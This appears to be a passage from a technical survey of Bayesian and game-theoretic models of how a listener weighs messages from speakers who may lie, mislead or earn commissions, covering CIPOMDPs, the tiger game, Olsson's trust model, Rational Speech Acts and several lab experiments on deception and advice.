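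3. For each state that might come next, multiply the old probability by the probability of that change of state, the probability of the new observation, and the probability that the old table gives to the message.
4. Add together the results for identical combinations, and scale everything to add up to 1.

The number of possible tables grows quickly because each past message may belong to either state. Thirty messages spread evenly over the four kinds allow 5,184 tables with only two states. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz therefore also use a *particle filter*, which replaces the full list with a fixed number of samples, each consisting of one state and one table. The filter randomly moves each sample to a new state according to the rules of the game. It then weights each sample by how well that sample predicted the observation and the message, and draws a new set of samples in proportion to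 the weights.

Storing counts as part of the state comes from *Bayes-adaptive POMDPs*, in which an agent learns how its actions change the world and how accurate its observations are. *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (Ng, Boakye and colleagues, 2012) extended this to agents that model an opponent. The agent can't see what its opponent observes, so it has to hold beliefs about the opponent's counts as well as its own, which makes the problem exponentially larger. In the tiger game, it earned more reward than an agent that started with the same model and didn't learn. The literal listener avoids this growth because it doesn't model an opponent.

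Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz tested their listener in the tiger game with an agent that listened on every turn. In one set of runs, it received the same message each time. They compared the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty, with that of a POMDP agent that received no messages. The agent with messages reduced its entropy further at every sensor accuracy and every level of random tiger movement they tried. It therefore became more certain, but entropy doesn't measure whether a belief is correct.

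The experimenters also checked more directly whether the listener could learn the speaker's habits. They drew a random message distribution for each state and let the agent interact for 30 steps in each of ten runs. With both the exact update and the particle filter, the agent learned distributions close to the true ones. In runs that compared the two methods, the filter's beliefs moved closer to the exact ones as the number of samples increased.

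In these tests the speaker's habits never changed. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a more sophisticated agent might exploit their listener with a bait-and-switch strategy, and leave that case for later work.

### Using one message twice

A single update changes both the listener's belief about the state and its trust in the speaker. The listener may therefore mistakenly revise its trust based on a message, then use the revised trust to weigh that same message. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call this *pre-screening* in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*.

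In the three-value example, agreement with the sensor raises the speaker's average reliability from 0.5 to 0.73. A pre-screener would then apply this new reliability to the same message, give it a likelihood ratio of 2.75, and arrive at a belief in L of 0.94 instead of 0.85. If the speaker had said "R" instead, its average reliability would fall to 0.27. The pre-screener would then treat the speaker as a probable inverter and count "R" as evidence for L, with the same ratio of 2.75 and the same belief of 0.94. Either message makes the pre-screener more confident in what its sensor showed, so it could have predicted the increase before the speaker said anything. This can't happen in a correct update, because if one possible message would raise a belief, another must lower it.

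The joint update avoids the mistake because each row of the table has a single fixed reliability, and the listener applies the message to each row once, using that reliability. The listener then calculates both its belief and its trust from the same updated rows.

Hsiaw and Cheng argue that people pre-screen, and derive several familiar patterns from this. First impressions of an expert's credibility have a lasting effect on beliefs about the state, people who meet the same experts in a different order end up disagreeing, and confirmation bias and overconfidence arise without further assumptions. These patterns can arise even among people who start with the same priors and receive the same information.

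However, disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone has pre-screened. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model in which beliefs move apart simply because people start with different views of how reliable their sources are. Suppose two listeners both consider L and R equally likely, but one thinks a source is right two thirds of the time and the other only one third. When the source says "L", both listeners update correctly from their own priors, and the first's belief in L rises to 0.67 while the second's falls to 0.33.

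### Judging a source by the plausibility of its claims

Many listeners can't check a source's claims against outcomes or their own observations. *Knowledge through social networks* gives the example of climate scientists, whom most people never deal with in person, and describes two strategies. A listener can assign the source a fixed, moderate probability of being right, such as 0.66. Or the listener can raise its trust in the source after plausible claims and lower it after implausible ones.

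The best-known model of the second strategy is Olsson's, also called the Olsson–Angere model. Write *p* for the listener's belief in a claim and *E* for the source's average reliability, both before the message. When the source asserts the claim, the belief becomes

E·p / (E·p + (1 − E)(1 − p))

and the listener multiplies its density for each reliability *x* by

(x·p + (1 − x)(1 − p)) / (E·p + (1 − E)(1 − p))

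Both formulas use the old values, so the model doesn't pre-screen, and its answer for a single message is correct. Its answer is wrong when the source speaks again about the same claim, because the model stores belief and trust separately and doesn't record how they depend on each other.

Suppose the listener starts with a belief of 0.5 in L and a trust of Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of two thirds, and the source says "L" four times. Olsson's model raises the belief in L to 0.97. The joint update raises it only to 0.83, because a source that is usually wrong would also repeat itself if the state were R. With these starting values, the correct odds in favour of L are simply

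(number of "L" reports + 1) / (number of "R" reports + 1)

The order of the reports makes no difference to this formula, but it does in Olsson's model. Two reports of "L" followed by two of "R" leave the belief in L at 0.51, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.49.

Merdes and colleagues accept that the joint update is the correct one by Bayesian standards but doubt that it is very useful. A listener would have to either foresee every report, or remember them all and recalculate from the start after each one. The prior for reliability also keeps affecting the result, however many reports arrive. If 80% of a source's reports say "L" over a very long run, the formula settles at odds of 4 to 1, and further reports in the same proportion won't change that. They add that what the listener learns about the source doesn't affect its belief in the claim, since that belief is the same as if all the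 reports had arrived at once.

The objection about memory is weaker in this small case, because two counts reproduce the joint update exactly. The other objections apply when every report concerns the same claim and the listener has no other evidence, but they don't apply to the literal listener, which uses its sensor to check the speaker on one question and applies what it learned to the next.

Bovens and Hartmann's model has a further problem when applied jointly to repeated reports from one source. In the model, a reliable source never errs, so a source that contradicts itself once must be answering at random, and the listener then ignores everything it has said about the claim.

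Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to measure how well such strategies work. An isolated agent received ten reports about one claim from one source. They varied both the source's true reliability and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One agent used Olsson's model, starting from Beta(2, 1), and another kept its trust fixed at 0.66.

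Revising trust brought almost no benefit. When both agents started with a belief of 0.5 in the claim, their errors were nearly the same, and the agent that revised its trust did slightly worse with sources that were right well over half the time. Both did badly with a source that was usually wrong. Merdes and colleagues added an agent that used Bovens and Hartmann's model one report at a time, and its results were almost identical to those from Olsson's model.

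The joint formula can also fail with bad sources, as the sequential shortcut does. Suppose the state is R and a consistent liar says "L" ten times. An agent that starts out mildly trusting the source has no evidence to distinguish this liar from an honest speaker, so the joint formula gives odds of 11 to 1 for L, a probability of 0.92 for the wrong answer. An agent that starts out neutral, with an average reliability of 0.5 and no view about the claim, learns nothing from the reports.

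Once the agents knew how often such claims were true, they could compare the reports with that base rate, and Olsson's agent made better use of bad sources than the other agents did. When nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, its trust came close to the source's real reliability, but it relied so heavily on the base rate that it almost ignored the reports. With very good sources, it did worse than the fixed-trust agent and worse than it had without the base rate.

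Von Sydow and colleagues then placed 50 agents in a network, where each had a 10% chance of fresh evidence at every step and could pass its view to its neighbours if it was at least 80% sure. The claim was always true. Whether the evidence was right 66%, 80% or 90% of the time, communicating agents were on average closer to the truth after 50 steps than isolated agents with the same evidence. Among the communicating agents, those that revised their trust were closer to the truth at first, but those with fixed trust caught up, and overtook them when the evidence was right 66% of the time.

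The agents that revised their trust fell behind because some networks split into opposing groups. Once an agent considers a neighbour more often wrong than right, it counts the neighbour's disagreement as support for its own view, and the split becomes stable. Von Sydow and colleagues expect that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually beat all the others, but they didn't run the simulation long enough to check. They expect this because those agents' beliefs approach the truth whenever their evidence is right more than half the time.

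### Many agents with compressed records

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models a group in which every agent keeps records on every other. The agents talk in pairs, always about the honesty of one group member, who may be one of the two speaking. Each agent tries to gain a reputation for honesty but lies at its own fixed rate.

Each agent stores a Beta distribution for every member of the group, including itself. The distribution's two parameters are roughly how many honest and how many dishonest statements the agent believes that member has made. These counts can be fractional, so an agent can record a statement that it only partly believes.

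The agents have little firm evidence. Each knows when it is lying itself, and most agents "blush" during 10% of their lies, which reveals the lie. A statement without a blush is only slight evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Otherwise, an agent relies on the speaker's reputation and on how closely the statement fits what it already believes. Liars exploit this by estimating what the listener believes and sending a slightly altered version of it.

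A complete record would include who said what about whom, and how far the listener trusted each speaker at the time. The agents keep only the two numbers for each member. Suppose Ann thinks well of Carol mainly because Bob vouched for her, and then Bob blushes while talking about somebody else. With the complete record, Ann would lower her opinion of both Bob and Carol. With only the two numbers, she can lower her opinion of Bob but can't correct her opinion of Carol, because she has no record that it came mainly from him.

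Enßlin and colleagues attribute several effects in their simulations to this loss of information, including echo chambers, self-deception, and group opinions that stop responding to new statements. They caution that some of the game's effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices.

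## Working out what the speaker would say from what it wants

A speaker's record shows how it behaved in the situations that produced the record. If Joe has told the guest the truth about the weather fifty times, she has good reason to believe his next forecast, but much less reason to believe what he says about a car he is selling, because he had nothing to gain from lying about the weather. A listener that only counts true and false messages can't allow for this difference, but one that models what Joe wants can ask whether he would gain from sending each message. The answer can change with the topic even if the listener's opinion of Joe stays the same.

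Gmytrasiewicz derives the sincerity term p(m | θ′) by asking what the speaker would say, given what it wants. Because θ′ includes the speaker's beliefs and aims, the listener can work out how much the speaker expects to gain from each message it could send.

### The softmax rule

The listener turns those expected gains into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

p(m | θ′) = exp(λ · U(m)) / Σ exp(λ · U(m′))

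U(m) is the utility the speaker expects from sending message *m*, and the sum runs over all the messages it could send, including silence. λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the message with the highest expected utility. If λ is 0, the speaker chooses at random, so its messages have a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever it wants. If λ is infinite, the speaker always sends its best message, or picks evenly among those tied for best. For values in between, better messages are more probable, and each extra unit of utility multiplies a message's odds against an alternative by exp(λ).

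Only the product of λ and U matters, so doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. A listener that sees only the messages therefore can't distinguish a careless speaker with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake. Gmytrasiewicz treats λ as fixed, but suggests that a listener could learn it from the speaker's behaviour, as a measure of the speaker's computing ability.

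Expected utility includes later consequences. Suppose that honesty has utility 0 for Joe, and that a prank gains him 1 as a joke but loses him 5 later, when the guest retaliates or stops believing him. If λ is 1, he plays the prank with probability 0.02. If he will never see her again, he loses nothing later, and the probability rises to 0.73. Gmytrasiewicz similarly concludes, without numbers, that the guest may be able to trust Joe if he knows she can punish him for lying, and that otherwise she may want to check the temperature herself.

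### Three speakers with different aims

Suppose a speaker knows which door the tiger is behind, and the listener starts at even odds. The speaker can say "L" or "R", and expects the listener to become 80% sure that the tiger is behind the door it names. A friendly speaker's utility is the probability the listener then assigns to the true door, and a hostile speaker's is the probability the listener assigns to the false one. Let λ be 3.

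If the tiger is on the left, the friendly speaker expects a payoff of 0.8 from saying "L" and 0.2 from saying "R". The difference is 0.6, so the odds that it says "L" are exp(3 × 0.6), or about 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. The hostile speaker's odds are reversed. A third speaker, like a salesman, gains when the listener believes L, wherever the tiger is.

| The speaker gains when the listener | Says "L" if the state is L | Says "L" if the state is R | Likelihood ratio of "L" |
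|---|---|---|---|
| is right | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| is wrong | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| believes L | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1 |

The hostile speaker behaves like the inverter, and the salesman like a source that nearly always makes the same claim. The listener can now derive these habits from the speakers' aims instead of assuming them.

A listener who models the speaker's aims can also give different weights to different messages from the same speaker, which a single honesty rate doesn't allow. If the speaker is friendly with probability 0.7 and otherwise a salesman for L, then "L" favours L by a likelihood ratio of 2.4, while "R" favours R by a ratio of 4.5. "R" is stronger evidence because the salesman would seldom say it, whereas both kinds of speaker would readily say "L".

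### Down to the literal listener

The 80% in this example is the speaker's prediction of how its listener will react, so it comes from the speaker's model of the listener. Deriving it takes three nested levels. A literal listener is at level 0. The speaker in the table is at level 1 because it models that listener, and the listener that uses the table is at level 2 because it models the speaker.

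Gmytrasiewicz gives the literal listener a simple rule:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × message

A message in a CIPOMDP is a probability distribution, so the listener can average it with its own belief, giving the message a weight of γ. If γ is 0.6, the listener's old belief in "left" is 0.5 and the message is "certainly left", the new belief is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

As Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges, this rule isn't Bayesian. Suppose a literal listener is already 90% sure of L and hears "80% left". Averaging lowers its belief to 84%. If the speaker had reached its 80% from even odds using separate evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply the listener's odds of 9 to 1 by 4 and raise its belief to 97%. The literal listener can't do this calculation because it has no model of how the speaker arrived at the message. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that the listener could increase γ when relying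 on messages has brought good results, but leaves the method for later work. In 2023, he and Adhikari designed a Bayesian replacement, a literal listener that learns what messages mean by counting them.

The choice of literal listener affects every level above it. In the example, the friendly speaker's "L" has a likelihood ratio of exp(λγ). With λ still at 3, the ratio is 1.8 if γ is 0.2, 6 if γ is 0.6, and 20 if γ is 1. If γ is 0, the literal listener ignores messages, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one to another and the level-2 listener learns nothing from them. If the literal listener took "L" to mean right, a friendly speaker would say "L" when the tiger was on the right. A level-2 listener that knows exactly what the speaker wants can therefore still misread the message if it assumes the wrong literal listener.

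The softmax speaker comes from the *Rational Speech Acts* (RSA) framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012 to explain how people understand more than a sentence's literal meaning. RSA's literal listener rules out every state in which the message is false and keeps its prior over the rest. For a message that names one state, this is the same as setting γ to 1.

Oktar and colleagues illustrate RSA with a dog owner who says "my pet barks" instead of "my pet is a mammal" to a listener deciding whether the pet is a dog or an elephant. Both sentences are true, but "mammal" would leave a literal listener at even odds. In the standard version of RSA, the speaker's utility is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth. With λ at 1, the softmax weights equal those probabilities, 1 for "barks" and 0.5 for "mammal", so the dog owner says "mammal" a third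 of the time. A truthful elephant owner always says "mammal", because "barks" would be false. A listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "mammal" should therefore put the probability of an elephant at 0.75.

Classical RSA assumes that speakers want to inform. Gmytrasiewicz keeps RSA's softmax rule but lets the speaker pursue any aim, which makes the recursion less stable. If the hostile speaker realises that its listener reverses its messages, it does better by telling the truth, and its "L" becomes evidence for L with a likelihood ratio of about 8.6. A listener that expected this would believe the message, so the speaker would go back to lying. Models of lying therefore need a way to stop this cycle.

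### Advice from someone who earns a commission

Most advisers are neither pure friends nor pure salesmen. The model by Oktar and colleagues mixes the two aims. If *b* is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 to 1, its utility from the listener's taking an action is

b × (listener's reward) + (1 − b) × (adviser's reward)

The adviser predicts how a literal listener would act on each possible recommendation, then chooses one by softmax. The vigilant listener infers its own likely reward from the recommendation and its beliefs about the adviser's benevolence and incentives.

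A simplified case shows how these interact. An adviser recommends one of two credit cards, and expects the listener to take it. The first card is better or worse for the listener by 1 unit, with equal probability, and pays the adviser a bonus that doesn't depend on which. With λ at 3, a recommendation of the first card leaves the listener with these probabilities that it is the better one:

| Benevolence | No bonus | Bonus worth 1 | Bonus worth 2 |
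|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The bonus makes the recommendation weaker evidence because the adviser may have made it to get the bonus. The effect is small for a benevolent adviser, who would recommend the better card anyway, and for a selfish one, whose advice was weak evidence even without the bonus. It is largest for an adviser who is between the two.

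Oktar and colleagues tested this pattern on 77 people, who imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card. The recommender earned a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card higher when they considered the recommender more altruistic, and lower when the bonus was larger. The bonus also lowered ratings less when the recommender seemed more altruistic, although that effect was small.

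When a stranger stood to earn a bonus, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so the recommendation made the card look worse than average. The simulation doesn't predict this. It treats the adviser's reward as independent of the listener's, so a selfish adviser's recommendation shouldn't change the listener's opinion of the card. Participants may have assumed that a company wouldn't pay $1,000 to promote a good card. The researchers also hadn't fitted the model to the ratings, so the study showed only that ratings moved in the predicted directions.

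*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) fitted the model to people's ratings. In its first experiment, 626 people rated the same 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, in stories about credit cards, houses or medical prescriptions. The correlation between average ratings and the model's predictions was 0.96 for cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. The model fits the averages closely, but each correlation rests on only 16 points and the model had three adjustable parameters. Each participant also saw all 16 combinations, which made the differences in incentives hard to miss.

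The second experiment, with 555 people, is a better test because the model and a rule of thumb such as "distrust anyone who is paid" predict opposite results. Suppose the adviser in the table earns the bonus only if the first card is better for the listener, and otherwise loses the same amount. At a benevolence of 0.5, a bonus worth 1 would then raise the listener's probability from 0.82 to 0.95 instead of lowering it to 0.66. When the payoffs were shared, participants trusted advice more as incentives grew, as the model predicts.

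These participants were judging imaginary advisers. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions in turn online. A competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and also reduced the influence of advice on the people who received it.

### Choosing lies and catching them

A speaker that wants to deceive has to consider what its listener will believe. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul describe a game in which both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten marbles out of the receiver's sight and reports how many are red. The sender earns more points for a higher report if the receiver accepts it, but loses points if the receiver correctly calls it a lie. The receiver loses points for a false accusation.

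In their model, the sender and receiver each make a softmax choice that depends on the other's. The sender weighs the value of each report against the chance of a challenge, and the receiver estimates the chance of a lie from what such a sender would report after each possible draw. To keep this recursion from going on forever, the sender has some probability, at each step, of assuming that the receiver challenges at a fixed rate.

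The model predicts that receivers will challenge high reports more than low ones. A receiver who ignored the sender's aims and challenged whatever was unlikely by chance would be equally suspicious of 1 and 9. In the first experiment, with 193 students, challenges rose with the number reported, as predicted, but there is little evidence on low reports because the computer opponent seldom made them. When reporting their own draws, students who drew few red marbles tended to give a number near the middle of the range, and those who drew more tended to tell the truth.

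*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, by the same three researchers, ends the recursion differently, with a receiver who challenges at random. A sender facing only such a receiver should always tell the biggest lie available, since a smaller lie is just as likely to be challenged. The model's sender instead expects a mixture of receivers who reason to different depths, which prevents the cycling between lying and telling the truth.

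In this later study, 212 students played 100 rounds against a computer that they believed was a person. The box was 20%, 50% or 80% red. Senders who gained from red marbles lied more often when they had drawn few of them. When they had drawn 5 red marbles, their fitted average lie was 4.8 for the 20% box, 5.5 for the 50% box and 6.3 for the 80% box. They told bigger lies where bigger numbers were more plausible, which a fixed reluctance to tell large lies wouldn't explain.

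The 4.8 figure fits the model less well. A sender who has drawn 5 red marbles and gains from red can't profit by reporting fewer, because an honest sender keeps its points even if the receiver challenges it. The researchers counted every false report as a lie, so some of these false reports were probably mistakes.

Receivers also took the payoffs into account. When the box was half red, they most readily accepted a report of about 3.6 from a sender who gained from red, and about 6.6 from one who gained from blue. But this isn't clean evidence that they reasoned about the sender's aims, because the scoring rules also affect which reports are worth challenging. A receiver trying to win by the widest margin should challenge a report of 7 if the chance of a lie is above 26%, but a report of 2 only if that chance is above 56%. Even a receiver who thought all reports equally likely to be lies would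 therefore challenge high ones more.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence about senders. The receiver could see only part of the box through a window, while the sender could see all of it and knew what the receiver saw. Among 258 students, the size of the lies depended far more on the mix the receiver saw than on the true mix (effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.003). Senders also lied more often when the receiver's view made high numbers plausible. They were less good at setting aside their own knowledge when the experimenters asked what the receiver believed, and their answers shifted somewhat towards the true mix.

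The researchers conclude that people reason at least two levels deep in this game, but their data don't establish an upper limit. Participants switched roles every round, which may have prompted them to consider the other role. The averages also don't show whether each individual reasoned this way.

### Misleading with true statements

Speakers can also deceive without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A listener that knows his aim can reason that he would have said "most" if that were true. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) extends RSA to speakers who want to persuade. It explains why a weak argument for a claim can make people believe the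 claim less, since a persuader would have used a stronger argument if one existed.

Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, represent helpful and misleading senders with a single exponent. The probability that a sender gives a hint is proportional to

(the receiver's belief in the truth after the hint)^α

α is 1 for a helpful sender, 0 for an inattentive one, and −1 for one who wants to conceal the truth. This sender is the RSA speaker with a logarithmic utility, except that the exponent α can be negative. A dog owner with an α of −1 who wasn't allowed to lie would say "mammal" twice as often as "barks". The receiver infers the truth and the sender's α together, just as the earlier tables combine the state with the type of speaker.

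The researchers tested the model with a game in which a pirate has to give an explorer a true hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine. The pirate can choose a helpful hint, an uninformative hint that fits all four maps, or a misleading hint that seems to point to a false map. The model predicts that a pirate will choose the misleading hint if the explorer is trusting, and the uninformative one if the explorer is suspicious or if the misleading hint would rule out too many false maps.

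In the first experiment, 120 students playing the pirate avoided misleading hints that gave away more information, as predicted. The explorer knew how many of the six crew members were deceivers, which varied from one to five, but the students' choices didn't depend on how much reason this gave the explorer to be suspicious. In the second experiment, the experimenters told participants directly whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 participants whose data they kept chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. So people took the explorer's suspicion into account when they were told about it, but not when they had to work it out from the make-up of the crew.

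Ransom and colleagues compared these results with the model's general pattern but didn't fit the model to the data. All of their participants were senders, so the experiments show what people expect from a listener but didn't test how well listeners infer a sender's aims.

### When the aims are hidden too

A listener can't see a speaker's aims any more than its sincerity, so a critic could say that the softmax rule only replaces one unknown with another. The experiments don't resolve this objection, because they showed participants the bonuses and payoffs. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* even excluded 44 people who didn't recognise that an adviser gains more from a better reward, such as a 5% commission instead of none.

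Messages alone may never reveal the speaker's aims. In the tiger example, a friendly speaker says "L" with probability 0.86 when the tiger is on the left, and a hostile speaker says it equally often when the tiger is on the right. Suppose the speaker answers the same question repeatedly, mostly with "L", and each answer is an independent softmax choice. If the listener starts with a 0.7 probability that the speaker is friendly, their belief that the tiger is on the left approaches 0.7 and stays there, and if they start at 0.4, it approaches 0.4. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that the same thing can happen when the speaker acts strategically. A bad speaker sends messages that could plausibly come from a good speaker in a different state, and listeners still disagree after infinitely many of them.

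The speaker's actions can break this tie. Gmytrasiewicz's softmax rule covers pairs of messages and physical actions, so the listener can work out how likely a speaker with given aims would be to both send the message and take the action. Suppose the speaker says "L" and then has to open a door itself, and the door without the tiger is worth 1 more to it than the other. With λ at 3, it picks the safe door 95% of the time, whether it is friendly or hostile. If it opens the right-hand door, the listener should put the probability of L at 0.97, and its trust rises from 0.70 to 0.92. If it opens the left-hand door, where it said the tiger was, the probability of L falls to 0.08 and trust to 0.33. Joe's shorts are evidence of the same kind, because he has to stand in the cold himself if he is telling the truth.

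This works only if the listener can see the speaker's action and the speaker cares more about the action's result than about the impression it makes. A hostile speaker might open the wrong door to win the listener's trust if it could gain enough from that trust later. The listener would then have to include that future gain in the speaker's utility.

A listener can also use what she knows about the speaker's payoffs. If the guest learns that Joe earns a commission on the car, she can discount his advice without knowing how selfish he is, by averaging over the possible values of *b*. In the credit card example, if *b* is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, a recommendation gives the first card a probability of 0.78 when there is no bonus and 0.61 when the bonus is worth 2.

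A listener may also be able to judge an adviser's intent from the advice itself. In a method from *Under the Influence* (2026), the listener first estimates the value *v*, from −1 to 1, of the situation that the advice would lead to, without seeing the adviser's argument. It then assumes that a benevolent adviser would give this advice with probability (1 + v)/2 and a malicious one with probability (1 − v)/2. If *v* is −0.4, Bayes' rule lowers an even chance of benevolence to 0.30, but the method deliberately moves only part of the way, to 0.46. In tests on language models, it reduced the harm from malicious advice but also the benefit from good advice. The method helps least when the listener most needs advice, because if the listener can't tell whether the advice is good, *v* is 0 and its estimate of the adviser doesn't change.

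## Combining observations, actions and messages over a conversation

In a single turn of a conversation, the guest may look out of the window, hear from Joe, and remember telling him something last night. Meanwhile the weather may change, and Joe may check his app again. The CIPOMDP belief update accounts for all of this in one formula, which she applies every turn.

### The update, factor by factor

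As before, *s* is the state, θ the speaker model, *m* the speaker's message and *o* what the speaker observes. Now add *z* for the listener's own observation, *a* for what the listener did, *d* for what the speaker did, and *n* for the message the listener sent. A prime marks a value after the turn. In these symbols, the update that Gmytrasiewicz derives as his Proposition 1 is

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) · p(m, d | θ) · p(s′ | s, a, d) · p(z | s′, a, d) · p(o | s′, a, d) · p(θ′ | θ, d, m, o, n)

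The sum runs over what the listener cannot see: the old state, the old speaker model, the speaker's action and the speaker's observation. The factors are:

- b(s, θ), the listener's old joint belief about the state and the speaker.
- p(m, d | θ), the probability that a speaker with this model would send this message and take this action. This is the sincerity term, which the softmax rule supplies.
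- p(s′ | s, a, d), how the two agents' actions change the state.
- p(z | s′, a, d), how well the new state explains what the listener itself observed.
- p(o | s′, a, d), how probable it is that the speaker observed *o*.
- p(θ′ | θ, d, m, o, n), a simulation of the speaker's own update. It equals 1 if a speaker who did, said, saw and heard these things would end up with the beliefs in θ′, and 0 otherwise.

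The speaker composes its message before making its latest observation, so the message depends on the old speaker model and is always one turn out of date. The listener's message, *n*, appears only in the last factor, because it can change the speaker's beliefs but not the state.

The speaker's action matters even when the listener can't see it. Suppose the listener in the tiger game is 94% sure that the tiger is on the left, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker has just opened a door. Opening a door moves the tiger at random, so before hearing anything new the listener should lower its belief to 90%.

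Gmytrasiewicz assumes that every message arrives exactly as the speaker sent it. Without this assumption, the listener would also need probabilities for what the speaker sent and for what the speaker received. He also assumes that the speaker's aims, senses and options stay the same and that only its beliefs change. The listener may be unsure whether Joe is a friend or a prankster, but the formula doesn't allow for a friend who becomes a prankster during the conversation.

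With several speakers, the listener needs a message factor and a simulation for each one. Kakarlapudi writes out this version in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* and points out that an agent with no model of a particular speaker cannot use that speaker's messages.

### What the listener has to remember

Gmytrasiewicz's second proposition is that the joint belief b(s, θ) is a *sufficient statistic* for the listener's history, so the listener can forget past messages, growls and actions. The guest doesn't need a transcript of last night's conversation, because her belief about what Joe now thinks already reflects what she told him.

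This works only if the belief is joint, as the earlier example with 0.62 and 0.70 showed, and a joint belief can become large. In the tiger game, two turns of listening without messages leave six possible combinations of the tiger's position and the speaker's belief, even though the game has only two states and two kinds of growl, and the listener knows the speaker's aims.

### Two agents listening at the doors

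In Gmytrasiewicz's worked example, two friendly agents start at even odds on whether the tiger is on the left or the right, and both listen at every step. Each hears a separate growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time. From step 2 on, each also tells the other its current probability that the tiger is on the left. Both are sincere, and each knows the other is.

At step 2 the listener has heard one growl from the left. It knows that the speaker has heard a growl too, but not from which side:

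| Tiger | Speaker's belief in L | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.24 |

At step 3 the listener receives the speaker's report of 0.6. A sincere speaker would send this only if its own belief were 0.6, so the listener rules out the second and fourth rows. The listener has also heard another growl from the left, so it multiplies the first row by 0.6 and the third by 0.4. This gives 0.216 and 0.064, which normalize to a belief in L of 0.77.

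The listener uses the report as evidence that the speaker heard a growl from the left. Three such growls give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. When the listener knows that the speaker is sincere and how well it hears, a report of the speaker's belief can be as useful as a report of the growl itself.

The listener then simulates the speaker's update. By now the speaker has heard a second growl and received the listener's report of 0.6. The speaker's belief is 0.77 if that growl came from the left and 0.6 if it came from the right. The listener gives these two cases probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

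If the listener keeps hearing growls from the left and the reports keep rising, its beliefs develop as follows:

| Step | Report received | Growls behind the belief | Belief in L | Belief without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Without messages, the listener would not reach 0.94 until step 8. With them it can open the right-hand door at step 5.

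The reports also help the listener predict what the speaker will do. In this version of the game, each agent gains 20 if they open the safe door together, but each loses 100 if they open different doors. With a belief of 0.94 that the right-hand door is safe, the listener can expect to gain about 16 by opening it if the speaker opens it too. If the speaker opens the left-hand door instead, the listener loses 100 wherever the tiger is.

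### Counting the same growl twice

The report at step 4 is the first that could mislead a careless listener. The speaker says 0.77, which is odds of 3.4 to 1. The listener's own odds were already 3.4 to 1, and the latest growl it heard has raised them to 5.1 to 1. If it treated the report as fresh evidence, it would multiply its odds by 3.4, reach 17 to 1, and believe L with probability 0.94.

That would be the right belief after seven growls from the left, but the listener has evidence of only five, three it heard itself and two the speaker heard. The speaker has since heard a third growl, but its report is a turn out of date and doesn't include it. The speaker's 0.77 is based on three growls, and the listener has already counted two of them: the first growl the listener heard, which it reported to the speaker, and the first the speaker heard, which the speaker reported a turn ago. Each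 contributed a factor of 1.5, so the listener should divide the report's odds by 1.5 twice. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for the one new growl, which raises the listener's odds from 5.1:1 to 7.6:1, a probability of 0.88.

The CIPOMDP update gives the same answer without an explicit division. The listener's simulation has already narrowed the speaker's belief to 0.77 or 0.6, depending only on where the speaker's second growl came from. When the speaker reports 0.77, the listener learns only where that growl came from.

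The error grows if both agents make it. They would count 1, 3, 7 and then 15 growls at steps 2 to 5, when each has evidence of only 1, 3, 5 and 7. By step 5 each would be 99.8% sure. If they open a door as soon as they are 94% sure, they will open it at step 4 and meet the tiger about 12% of the time instead of 6%.

A listener can separate old evidence from new only if the report is precise enough. Suppose the agents say "left" or "right" instead of giving a number. The speaker's first "left" still shows that its first growl came from the left. But by its second report, the speaker has heard one growl from the left and the listener has reported another, so it will say "left" whichever side its new growl came from. The second "left" sounds like confirmation but has a likelihood ratio of 1.

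The belief of 0.94 at step 5 also depends on the speaker's report of 0.88, which is correct only if the speaker avoided double counting when the listener told it 0.77. In Gmytrasiewicz's example, the speaker is a level-1 agent that models the listener as a literal one, with a weight on messages, γ, of 1. Such a listener adopts the last report it heard, so it would have believed 0.6 at step 3 and could not have reported 0.77. On a strict reading, the message the speaker received is impossible under its model. The last row of the table therefore assumes a speaker with a better model of the listener than the example gives it.

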